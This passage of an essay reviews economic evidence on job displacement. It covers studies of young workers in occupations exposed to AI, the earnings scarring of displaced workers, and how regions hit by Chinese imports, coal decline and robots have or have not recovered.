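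The automation of telephone switching is probably the clearest example of an economy adapting while the people who lost their jobs did not fully recover. It also came unusually close to complete automation of a job, because a mechanical switch took over the operator's main task entirely. The next generation found work because employers still needed people for tasks the switch could not do, such as typing letters and serving meals, but under full automation a machine could do those too.

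#### Four decades of American workers

In April 2026, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs published a study of technology and job loss since 1980. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* that the economists followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. They counted a job loss as technological if the worker's occupation was among those that technology was shrinking fastest in the decade of the loss.

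Over the ten years after losing a job, workers displaced by technology had real earnings growth nearly 10 percentage points lower than people who were never displaced, and 5 points lower than other displaced workers. If both they and the never-displaced started at $50,000, and the pay of the never-displaced rose to $60,000, theirs would reach about $55,000. They also took about a month longer to find a new job, which was often more routine than the old one. Those displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later.

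The bank's method cannot identify why a particular person lost a job. A typist whose employer went bankrupt in a recession would count as displaced by technology. The gap between the two groups of displaced workers may therefore partly reflect other differences between declining and stable occupations.

Goldman Sachs found that cumulative losses were about half as large for young, college-educated and urban workers, and argues that new graduates may cope better with AI than many people fear. The Social Security records support this for young men displaced in good times. But in recessions, displaced men in their twenties lost as large a share of their future earnings as men in their forties, which suggests that the advantage could vanish if AI and a recession destroyed jobs together. Goldman Sachs also found that workers displaced by technology fared worse in recessions, when the gap in unemployment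 between them and other displaced workers grew by about three weeks.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026) is a more direct attempt to assess who could cope, which scores 356 occupations on characteristics that would help their workers change jobs. It finds that workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI could do or speed up a large share of the tasks, tend to be relatively well equipped to move. This supports City Journal's argument that skilled office workers can adapt. But being able to move into another office job helps a paralegal much less if AI is also reducing the number of those jobs.

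Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers, or roughly 11 million people, over about a decade, according to Wallace in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment*. That is fewer than the approximately 25 million Americans who would lose jobs to closures, cuts and abolished positions in a decade at the rate of the past three years. The bank's forecast is therefore far from what people have in mind when they talk of a permanent underclass.

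### Americans displaced between 2023 and 2025

The most recent official count is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), based on a household survey in January 2026. From 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million Americans were displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, which covered 2021 to 2023. Another 4.1 million lost jobs they had held for less time.

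By January 2026, 66.1 percent of the long-tenured workers had a job again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent were not in the labour force. The share back in work was 72.9 percent for people aged 25 to 54 and 57.3 percent for those aged 55 to 64. These figures understate how many will eventually return, because some had lost their jobs only weeks before the survey.

The share of people who were back at work after losing a job had hardly changed in two years, but they were less likely to match their old pay. Among those who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in January 2024. Part of that fall may reflect inflation, because the survey doesn't adjust wages for it, and wages had risen unusually fast in the years before 2024.

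These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, because the survey does not include technology among its reasons for displacement. Abolished positions made up 44.4 percent of the total. AI may have caused some of these losses, but the survey would record a merger, a budget cut or a move to cheaper workers abroad the same way. The results by type of work show no clear pattern. Among workers displaced from the information industry, which includes software publishing, the share back in a job rose to 76.8 percent, while unemployment rose among those displaced from professional occupations.

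Conditions were much worse after the financial crisis. Only 49 percent of the 6.9 million long-tenured workers displaced between 2007 and 2009 had a job in January 2010. Davis and von Wachter point out that surveys of this kind tend to show smaller losses than earnings records do. The surveys have no comparison group, so a worker who earns the same as he did three years ago counts as fully recovered even if his former colleagues have had pay rises since.

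### How close this comes to an underclass

A worker who earned $60,000 and permanently loses 15 percent of it still earns $51,000. He could lose his house or a comfortable retirement, but he would not be at the bottom of the income distribution. Most displaced workers are in this position. They have jobs but earn less than they would have, a lasting loss that does not put them in a permanent underclass.

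Workers who lose their jobs and never work again come closest to a permanent underclass. Even in Spain, Italy and Portugal, they were at most a quarter of the long-tenured workers who lost their jobs in 2010. Many of them presumably had a working spouse or some savings, and whether their children also do badly is a separate question. Workers who were badly paid before they lost their jobs are at greater risk, because losing 15 percent of their earnings can push them into poverty.

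It is hard to estimate how much more workers would lose if AI displaced far more of them at once. In the Social Security data, each extra percentage point of national unemployment at the time of displacement added about 0.23 years of earnings to the loss. If that relationship held at 15 percent unemployment, a man displaced then would lose almost four years of earnings. But unemployment averaged less than 10 percent in every year that Davis and von Wachter studied, and losses could rise faster with unemployment once vacancies ran out.

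Full automation would also undermine how researchers measure the loss. The Pennsylvania, Social Security and seven-country studies compare displaced workers with similar people who kept their jobs, using those people's pay to estimate what the displaced workers would have earned. If AI pushed down everyone's pay by the same amount, the comparison would show no loss.

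## What AI has done to employment so far

There is little sign that AI has caused mass unemployment. The clearest effect it may have had so far is on people looking for a first job. Economists disagree about how much hiring of young people has fallen and how much of the fall is due to AI. Layoff statistics and research on displaced workers don't capture this effect, because they only cover people who had a job and lost it.

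### Young workers in American payroll data

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for more than 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly records from January 2021 to June 2026 for firms that were ADP clients throughout. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, a rating of how far language models could take over an occupation's tasks, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

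Researchers found no widespread job losses at the firms they studied. Total employment there grew by about 6 percent, and employment grew by about 4 percent even in the group of occupations most exposed to AI.

Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

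The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The study's first edition gave 13 percent, but that figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm, so comparing it with 19 percent exaggerates the growth. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 percent, because less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Some people who would have become programmers may have found other work, but the study counts jobs and cannot track people who never got one.

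Employers reduced their young workforce mostly by hiring fewer people. After 2022, the share of young workers leaving their jobs fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. Base pay hardly diverged between the two groups of occupations, even for new hires. Young people who still get jobs in the exposed occupations seem to earn about what they would have earned anyway, although the pay data leave out bonuses and shares.

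The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace work. Anthropic publishes data on Claude use that separate handing over a task, such as writing a whole report, from getting help with one, such as asking for comments on a draft. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that were one standard deviation higher on handing over tasks. The relationship weakened with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations where people used Claude more for help.

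This pattern is the best evidence that AI is partly responsible, because most other explanations would not predict it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which beginners have, more easily than knowledge gained from experience. That would fit the theory that AI removes the routine work that beginners do in return for training.

### How far to trust the 19 percent

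Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the decline. They tested several other explanations and found that the gap barely changes when they exclude technology firms or computer occupations, or when they account for remote work or each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by 18 percentage points less in the group of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed group. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves that gap to 9 points. If something else hurt young graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, the lower figure is closer to the effect of AI. But if AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

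Experience also seems to protect some workers less than others. In occupations where few people have degrees, employment in exposed and less exposed jobs diverged for workers up to age 30.

The relative decline of occupations exposed to AI began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, up to around November 2022, only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 points since then are consistent with an effect of AI but could also reflect other changes that hurt young workers.

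ADP's clients are larger than the average American employer and have more workers in exposed occupations. The table compares ADP's data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. Each figure is young people's employment growth in the most exposed occupations minus their growth in the least exposed, in percentage points, between 2022 and 2024.

| Industries | ADP | Government survey |
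|---|---|---|
| All | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The overall difference in the government survey is too small to distinguish from zero, so the 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole, although part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau adjusts its survey for immigration. The two sources' figures are close for the office industries where one would expect AI to matter most.

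### Why other studies find little or no effect

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. By December 2024, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Even daily users earned no more or less than they otherwise would have.

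Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI has also fallen in Denmark. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that did not. If AI were replacing beginners, one would expect a larger fall where chatbot use was encouraged. This finding seriously weakens the case that AI caused the decline in the American payroll data.

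This evidence does not settle the matter, however, because AI can reduce hiring at firms that don't use it. If a public relations agency's clients start writing their own press releases with AI, the agency needs fewer juniors even if its own staff don't use chatbots. A firm may also stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon. The Danish data also end in 2024, before AI agents could complete a day's programming work, while the American gap has continued to widen.

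French evidence is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Other studies measure unemployment instead of employment. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the American government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 from June to August 2026. Fairlie and Wu expected this to be the first summer in which AI's effect might be large enough to detect. The graduates' unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, or relative to older graduates or young people without degrees.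 Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points without changing the conclusion.

The payroll study's findings and Fairlie and Wu's could both be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, and the payroll data show young people's jobs growing in less exposed occupations. The household survey also includes fairly few recent graduates, so it could miss a small increase.

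Results also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Brookings, a Washington think tank, notes that some clerical occupations rank high for what AI could do but low for how much their workers use it. It considers the evidence inconclusive, partly because one study found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, as interest rates rose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the employment gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment in a 14 October analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

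There is now evidence from three countries that young people's hiring or employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. The decline is therefore probably real, but it is much less certain how much of it AI caused.

### Workers over 55

Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, checked whether Americans aged 55 or over who had a job still had one a year later. The results were less reassuring than the payroll data, in which older workers in occupations exposed to AI look safe.

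Before ChatGPT, people in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than similar people in other jobs, perhaps because office work is less physically demanding. Most of that difference has since disappeared. Much of the increase in people stopping work came from unemployment, and Sanzenbacher found no significant increase in retirement. The table shows his estimates of how many workers in each occupation stop working within a year when only the effect associated with AI exposure changes.

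| Occupation, from least to most exposed | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

Among 1,000 older programmers, about 111 would stop working within a year instead of 87. Some of them will find other jobs, but older displaced workers return to work less often than younger ones.

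The payroll study found that fewer people of every age were leaving their employers, which does not necessarily contradict this. Those departures include people who move straight to another job, so if such moves become rarer, total departures can fall even while more people end up out of work.

Sanzenbacher warns that the Trump administration's cuts to government research may have hit jobs exposed to AI especially hard, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is. But hiring by AI start-ups may be hiding some of the damage.

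### Unemployment and layoffs blamed on AI

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. But Rainey notes in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) that the labour force also shrank by a million. Unemployment therefore fell without an increase in the number of people with jobs.

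The labour force can shrink because of retirement, lower immigration or discouragement. Only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them, so there is little sign that AI has caused large numbers of people to give up.

Some employers blame AI for layoffs. American employers announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November 2026, 41 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21 percent, to AI, according to the firm's figures in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The cuts attributed to AI equal less than 0.1 percent of the American labour force, but there were 160 percent more of them than in the same months of 2025.

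The number of job cuts that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. It was 20,992 in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes that many of the November cuts came from insurers and makers of consumer products. Technology companies had been more prominent before. Some of these jobs will not disappear for years. Procter & Gamble, for example, announced in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

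Employers' explanations can overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. Brookings observes that a chief executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. But a company that stops recruiting junior workers has no layoffs to announce, so Challenger's count leaves out the drop in junior hiring, the effect with the best evidence.

### What a missed first job costs

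To estimate how much a bad start to a career reduces earnings, economists have compared people who finished college in recessions with those who finished in better years. Lisa Kahn (2010) studied white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. Each extra percentage point of unemployment at graduation lowered their starting wages by about 6 to 7 percent and their wages 15 years later by about 2.5 percent.

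Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found much smaller losses among Canadian men. A recession that raised unemployment by five points cut graduates' initial earnings by about 9 percent. The loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. Their estimate is probably more precise, because they used university and tax records for many graduates, while Kahn used a much smaller survey.

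If the loss falls steadily from 9 percent to zero over ten years, it adds up to 45 percent of one year's pay, or $22,500 for someone who would have earned $50,000 a year. Men who lost long-held jobs in good times lost about three times as much, measured in years of pay. But losses varied widely around the Canadian average, and graduates with the weakest prospects sometimes never caught up.

The Canadian graduates started at firms that paid less and recovered by moving to better ones. If entry-level jobs in exposed occupations do not return, fewer people will be able to recover this way, and recession studies will understate the harm. A permanent loss of entry-level work would also harm every later graduating class, not just the few that a recession affects.

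Recession studies could also overstate the harm. Most employers cut hiring in a recession, but employers are still hiring young people in occupations less exposed to AI. AI may also make it easier to enter an occupation later. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other employed workers' earnings. But they may have been unusually ambitious and would have done well anyway. If AI later lowers the pay of senior staff, graduates who never got started will also have lost less by missing that career.

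### How many exposed workers could change jobs

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre, estimates how well workers could cope with losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of all workers in the study, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt. Most of them do clerical or administrative work.

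The index combines four characteristics of each occupation:

- **Savings:** the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.
- **Location:** how densely jobs are concentrated where the workers live.
- **Skills:** how similar the occupation's skills and activities are to those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that are large or expected to grow.

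Manning and Aguirre measure how far each occupation is from the average on all four, give them equal weight, and rank the results from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means an occupation's average worker has more capacity to adapt than 75 percent of American workers.

| Occupation | AI exposure | Capacity to adapt | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
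| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

These scores describe occupations, and people in the same occupation can differ greatly. A 23-year-old web designer gets the same score as a colleague with 20 years of savings, and a graduate who has never found a job has no score. Savings let people search for longer and avoid hardship, but most studies find that they do little to raise pay in the next job.

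The skills score assumes that there will be other jobs to move to. For each possible destination j, it uses current employment E, similarity s and expected employment growth g:

skills score = Σ E_j × s_j × (1 + g_j) ÷ Σ E_j × (1 + g_j)

Suppose a clerk could move to two occupations of equal size. One has a similarity of 0.9 but is expected to shrink by 20 percent, and the other has a similarity of 0.3 and is expected to grow by 20 percent. The clerk's score is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2) ÷ (0.8 + 1.2), or 0.54. The score would be 0.6 if neither occupation were expected to change. It would be the same if both were expected to lose 90 percent of their jobs, because an equal percentage decline in both cancels out of the formula.

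The final ranking is also relative, so about half of all workers would have above-median capacity to adapt even if there were hardly any vacancies. The growth figures come from official projections for 2024 to 2034, and the index does not separately lower the value of a job a worker could move into if AI could do that job too.

Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that their index relies on evidence from smaller disruptions. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations, workers who now seem adaptable could have few other jobs to move to.

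## Whether regions recover from losing their main industries

Research has found that employment in depressed regions can stay low for decades, and that fewer people leave than economists long expected. Economists had thought enough workers would move to jobs elsewhere for a region's unemployment to return to normal within several years. Where jobs do come back, they go mostly to newcomers and young people.

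### The expectation that workers would move

In *Regional Evolutions* (1992), Blanchard and Katz studied how American states had adjusted to job losses since 1950. Unemployment in a typical state rose at first, but returned to its usual level relative to the rest of the country within five to seven years because workers left the state. Wages took about ten years to recover. The lost jobs did not come back, and a state that unexpectedly lost 1 percent of its jobs ended up with about 1.5 percent fewer than it would otherwise have had.

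Lower wages alone give people little reason to leave, because housing also becomes cheaper. Suppose a household earns $40,000 and pays $12,000 in rent. If pay falls by 5 percent, the household loses $2,000, but a 15 percent fall in rent saves it $1,800. Blanchard and Katz concluded that people move mainly because they can't find work.

However, they had no direct data on migration, so they assumed that when employment fell, any missing workers who were neither unemployed nor out of the labour force had left the state. In *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States*, Dao, Furceri and Loungani (2017) checked this assumption against records of actual moves. The older method implies that when a state loses ten jobs, six workers leave within a year. Dao and colleagues found no statistically significant net out-migration in the first year, when almost all the loss showed up as unemployment.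 Population still adjusted in the long run, but the response had weakened since the early 1990s.

*The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions* (Hershbein and Stuart, 2023) casts doubt on whether regions recover. It compares American metropolitan areas after five recessions between 1973 and 2009. If one area lost 10 percent more of its jobs than another during a recession, the employment gap between them was still about 11 percent seven to nine years after the recession ended. Half of the gap came from a smaller population and half from a smaller share of residents in work. After the last two of these recessions, the hardest-hit areas lost population because fewer people moved in, even though fewer people also moved out.

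Hershbein and Stuart also examined why earlier studies had found a full recovery. They simulated regions in which the share of people in work never recovered, then analysed them with Blanchard and Katz's method, which wrongly indicated a recovery. The error would have been serious even with 100 years of data.

Their own estimates compare places, so a lasting gap means that a hard-hit city stayed behind one that was hit less hard, though both may have grown. The losses also appear in research that follows people. In *Employment hysteresis from the great recession*, the economist Danny Yagan grouped Americans by where they lived before the financial crisis. For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose between 2007 and 2009, people who had lived there were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have any job in 2015.

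### American areas exposed to Chinese imports

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 3 percent in 1991 to almost 18 percent in 2015. Many economists thought Americans who lost factory jobs would move to places with less foreign competition, spreading the damage thinly across the country, according to Brookings' *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021).

Autor, Dorn and Hanson tested this in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) by comparing 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people both live and work. For each industry, they calculated the growth in imports from China as a share of the American market. They measured each zone's exposure by averaging these figures, weighted by each industry's share of local employment. Suppose a fifth of a zone's workers make furniture, and extra Chinese imports equal 15 percent of the American furniture market. If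 the zone's other industries face no new competition from China, its exposure is 3 percentage points.

American imports from China can also rise because Americans are buying more, which would not hurt local factories in the same way. Autor and colleagues therefore used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the import growth caused by changes in China itself.

Chinese competition reduced the share of working-age Americans in manufacturing by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, or 55 percent of the decline since 2000. The share with any job fell by about 86 percent of that amount, so work in other sectors made up for little of the loss. Chinese competition stopped intensifying around 2010, but employment in exposed areas was still depressed in 2019.

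Autor and colleagues also compared incomes in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure with those in a zone at the 25th. Between 2000 and 2019, income per person grew about 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed zone, although this estimate is only borderline statistically significant. Government benefits per person grew about 2.7 points more there. The income figure already includes those benefits, so they offset only part of the loss.

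Most of the extra benefits came from Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, and Medicare, which provides health insurance to older and disabled people. Working-age people generally get these only by retiring or by showing they are medically unable to work. Spending on programmes for poor households hardly rose. Most of the extra support therefore went to people who had left the labour force, many of them probably for good.

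North Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed to Chinese imports, but they had very different starting points. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age people in North Hickory had a manufacturing job and 16 percent had a degree. In Raleigh, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had a degree.

In zones with fewer graduates than the national median, each extra percentage point of exposure lowered the share of people in manufacturing by 1.7 points and the share in any job by 2.5 points, so local shops and services must also have cut jobs. Even so, people did not leave these places in greater numbers.

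Zones with more graduates did better. Their income losses had almost disappeared by 2016, and the share of people in work eventually rose. But they recovered partly in the way Blanchard and Katz described, by losing people. Each extra point of exposure reduced their working-age population by about 9 percent by 2019.

### How jobs can return without the workers recovering

A place's employment figures do not show whether the people who lost their jobs found new ones. In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) used employers' records to follow individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. The table shows what happened in a commuting zone whose exposure to Chinese imports was one standard deviation above average, compared with an average zone. The first three rows give jobs per 100 people of working age in 2000.

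| Change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of people in work (percentage points) | −1.4 | About −1 |

By 2019, exposed places had more than regained the lost jobs, but a smaller share of their people seemed to be working. This can happen if the working-age population grows faster than the number of jobs. Suppose a place has 100,000 people of working age and 70,000 jobs. It loses 1,400 factory jobs and gains 3,500 others, which leaves it with 72,100. If its working-age population grows by 5 percent in the same period, the share in work falls from 70 to 68.7 percent.

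Health care and education provided more than half of the new jobs, and shops and restaurants provided most of the rest. Almost all the job growth after 2010 came from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Women and college graduates gained the most. Former factory workers accounted for less than 6 percent of the growth outside manufacturing.

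The new jobs also paid less. About 62 percent of the net gain was in jobs that would have ranked in the bottom third of American earnings in 2000, and only 6 percent was in the top third. Graduates gained jobs at every pay level, while people without degrees lost well-paid jobs and gained low-paid ones.

Among people who worked in factories in more exposed areas in 2000, employment fell in the first decade but by 2019 had mostly caught up with that of factory workers in less exposed areas. Their pay recovered less fully. Those who started in the bottom or middle third of earnings were less likely to reach the top third, even if they stayed in manufacturing. Workers who had been well paid in 2000 nearly regained their position.

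They were also less likely to have moved. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share working in another area in 2019 was 1.6 percentage points lower, and the share working outside manufacturing in the same area was 2.5 points higher. Family ties and a lack of savings may have kept people where they were. The places they would have moved to may also have been losing factory jobs.

Some of the money for the new jobs probably came from outside the region. When former factory workers retire, Medicare pays for their treatment, and local hospitals hire nurses and cleaners. Autor and colleagues suggest that this federal money partly replaced what the region used to earn by selling goods. If they are right, some places that once exported furniture now depend on health care for retirees, funded by taxpayers elsewhere.

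The size of the jobs recovery is uncertain. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* found hardly any growth outside manufacturing and no sign that exposed places gained people. It adjusted for more of the differences that existed between places in 2000, which may partly explain why its results differ from those of *Places versus people*. When *Places versus people* adjusted for earlier population trends, its estimate of growth in the working-age population fell from 5 to about 3 percent. Both papers estimate that the share of people in work was still lower in 2019, but the estimate in *Places versus people* is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

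### Coalfields

Coal mining declined before Chinese imports surged, so researchers can follow the effects of its decline for longer. American coal employment fell from about 264,000 in 1979 to 80,000 in 2000. Autor and colleagues found that areas more dependent on coal still had a lower share of people in work in 2006, and that their populations did not shrink noticeably until about 25 years after the decline began. The average effect was much smaller than that of Chinese imports because few places mined coal.

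Britain's coalfields lost their industry more abruptly. About 170 pits were open when the miners' strike began in 1984, and the last deep mine closed in 2015. In 1996, the geographers Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill noted that recorded unemployment in the coalfields had barely changed since the early 1980s despite enormous job losses, mainly because many men had stopped looking for work and were claiming sickness benefits. Some had health problems from mining but might have found work in a stronger local economy.

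The unemployment rate can be a misleading measure of whether a region has recovered. It can return to normal because people find jobs, move away or stop looking for work, and only the first of these is good news for the people who stayed.

By 2004, new jobs for men had replaced about 60 percent of the coal jobs lost since 1981, according to later work by Beatty, Fothergill and Ryan Powell. According to a 2019 report, the former coalfields had about 55 jobs for every 100 working-age residents, compared with about 73 in Britain as a whole. Many residents commute to nearby cities, so this gap overstates how many lack work. But a generation after most pits had closed, these areas still had not regained their old role as places to work.

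### Industrial robots

Robots are a closer comparison for AI than imports or pit closures, because they let a factory stay open with fewer workers rather than ending local production. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo studied robots in American commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured each zone's exposure to robots by combining its mix of industries with the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe, much as the research on Chinese imports used other countries' trade.

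One extra robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of local people in work by about 0.4 percentage points and local wages by about 0.8 percent, compared with places that had no new robots. That is a loss of roughly six local jobs per robot. The estimated national loss was closer to three, because cheaper goods benefited other regions.

Marius Faber, Andrés Sarto and Marco Tabellini found that exposure to robots noticeably reduced an area's population, mainly because fewer people moved in, while exposure to Chinese imports did not. They attribute the difference to robots also reducing jobs outside manufacturing. A firm that automates may need fewer local suppliers and accountants, and its remaining workers spend less in local shops.

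The local labour market was therefore not protected just because the factory stayed open. But the United States gained only about one robot per 1,000 workers over those 17 years, and many were in car factories. The estimates come from slow, narrow automation, and they do not follow places long enough to show whether employment eventually returned.

### Why some places recover

Pittsburgh is a well-known example of an American city that recovered. After its steel industry collapsed, it added jobs in health care, robotics and software. Researchers usually give much of the credit to its universities and hospitals. Carnegie Mellon University, for example, opened its Robotics Institute in 1979, before most of the mills had closed, so the city already had robotics research to build on.

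The recovery took decades and did not restore the city's population, which fell from about 677,000 in 1950 to 303,000 in 2020. Most steelworkers also suffered lasting losses of earnings.

Boston also replaced factories with medicine and biomedical research, but Philadelphia, which has major universities and hospitals too, struggled for much longer. Autor and colleagues consider the successes exceptions. They cite research on all American metropolitan areas since 1980, which found that new health care jobs fell far short of making up for the lost factory work.

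A region's decline can cause further decline. When a large employer closes, house prices fall and the local government collects less property tax. If the government then cuts schools, policing or road repairs, the area becomes less attractive to firms and families. Homeowners may be unable to sell for enough to buy somewhere else. Falling prices also make it harder to start a business, because many founders borrow against their homes. The people most able to leave are often young, and when they go, local businesses lose customers and future employees.

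Specialisation can make this worse. A town with many furniture factories also has timber suppliers, machine repairers and workers who know the trade. Each closure leaves the remaining factories with fewer of them, so the decline can continue after the original shock has ended. Autor and colleagues found larger losses in specialised areas, but could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

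Cheap housing can also help a place recover. It lowers costs for new firms, makes modest wages go further, and attracts people priced out of other cities. But if there are few jobs, it mainly attracts or keeps people who don't expect to find work. Universities and a varied economy probably matter because they give people a reason to move there besides low rent.

### Where AI would cause the most disruption

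Chinese imports did the most damage in small and medium-sized factory towns, especially in the American South-East and Midwest. Work that AI could do is concentrated elsewhere. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a Brookings analysis by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), maps the workers who are both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to change jobs. Most of them do clerical work, and about 86 percent are women.

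These workers make up 3.9 percent of employment nationally and between 2.4 and 6.9 percent in metropolitan areas. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and some small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* shows that large cities have lower shares of these workers but the greatest numbers. That is somewhat reassuring, because research on firm closures finds that displaced workers do better in larger labour markets.

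No metropolitan area depends on vulnerable office workers as much as North Hickory depended on factories. If AI eliminated a third of these office jobs everywhere, the area with the highest share would lose 2.3 percent of its jobs and the area with the lowest would lose 0.8 percent. If 70 percent of working-age people have jobs, the difference is about one job per 100 working-age people. That is less than the 1.4 factory jobs per 100 that each additional standard deviation of exposure to Chinese imports eliminated. Clerical losses alone would probably widen the gaps between American regions less than those imports did.

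State capitals and college towns have some further protection. Governments and universities rarely close or move, and they may cut staff more slowly than private firms. The evidence on Chinese imports suggests that places with many college graduates recover better. But a laid-off secretary in a college town like Laramie may benefit little from its recovery, just as former factory workers got few of the new hospital jobs.

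The regions most at risk would change if AI also replaced the highly paid workers whom Manning and colleagues consider adaptable. These workers are most concentrated in San Jose and Seattle. A programmer there may have savings and transferable skills, but local restaurants, builders and schools depend on programmers' pay. The adaptability scores do not measure what would happen to a city that lost much of its main source of income. Technology hubs could then decline as factory towns did, though they would have richer residents and more universities.

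### If every region loses jobs at once

Moving helps people escape a local slump only if employers elsewhere are hiring. A clerk who leaves Springfield is no better off if offices in Chicago are cutting the same jobs.

A national shock can still leave some places better off than others. Dao and colleagues found that Americans' moves responded more strongly to regional differences during recessions, mainly because more people moved to the states that were doing relatively well. If AI eliminated office work but left a shortage of electricians or care assistants, people could move to where those jobs were. Moving would not help under full automation, because no region would need their labour. Exposed areas also could not recover by creating new jobs for young people and newcomers, because machines could do those jobs too.

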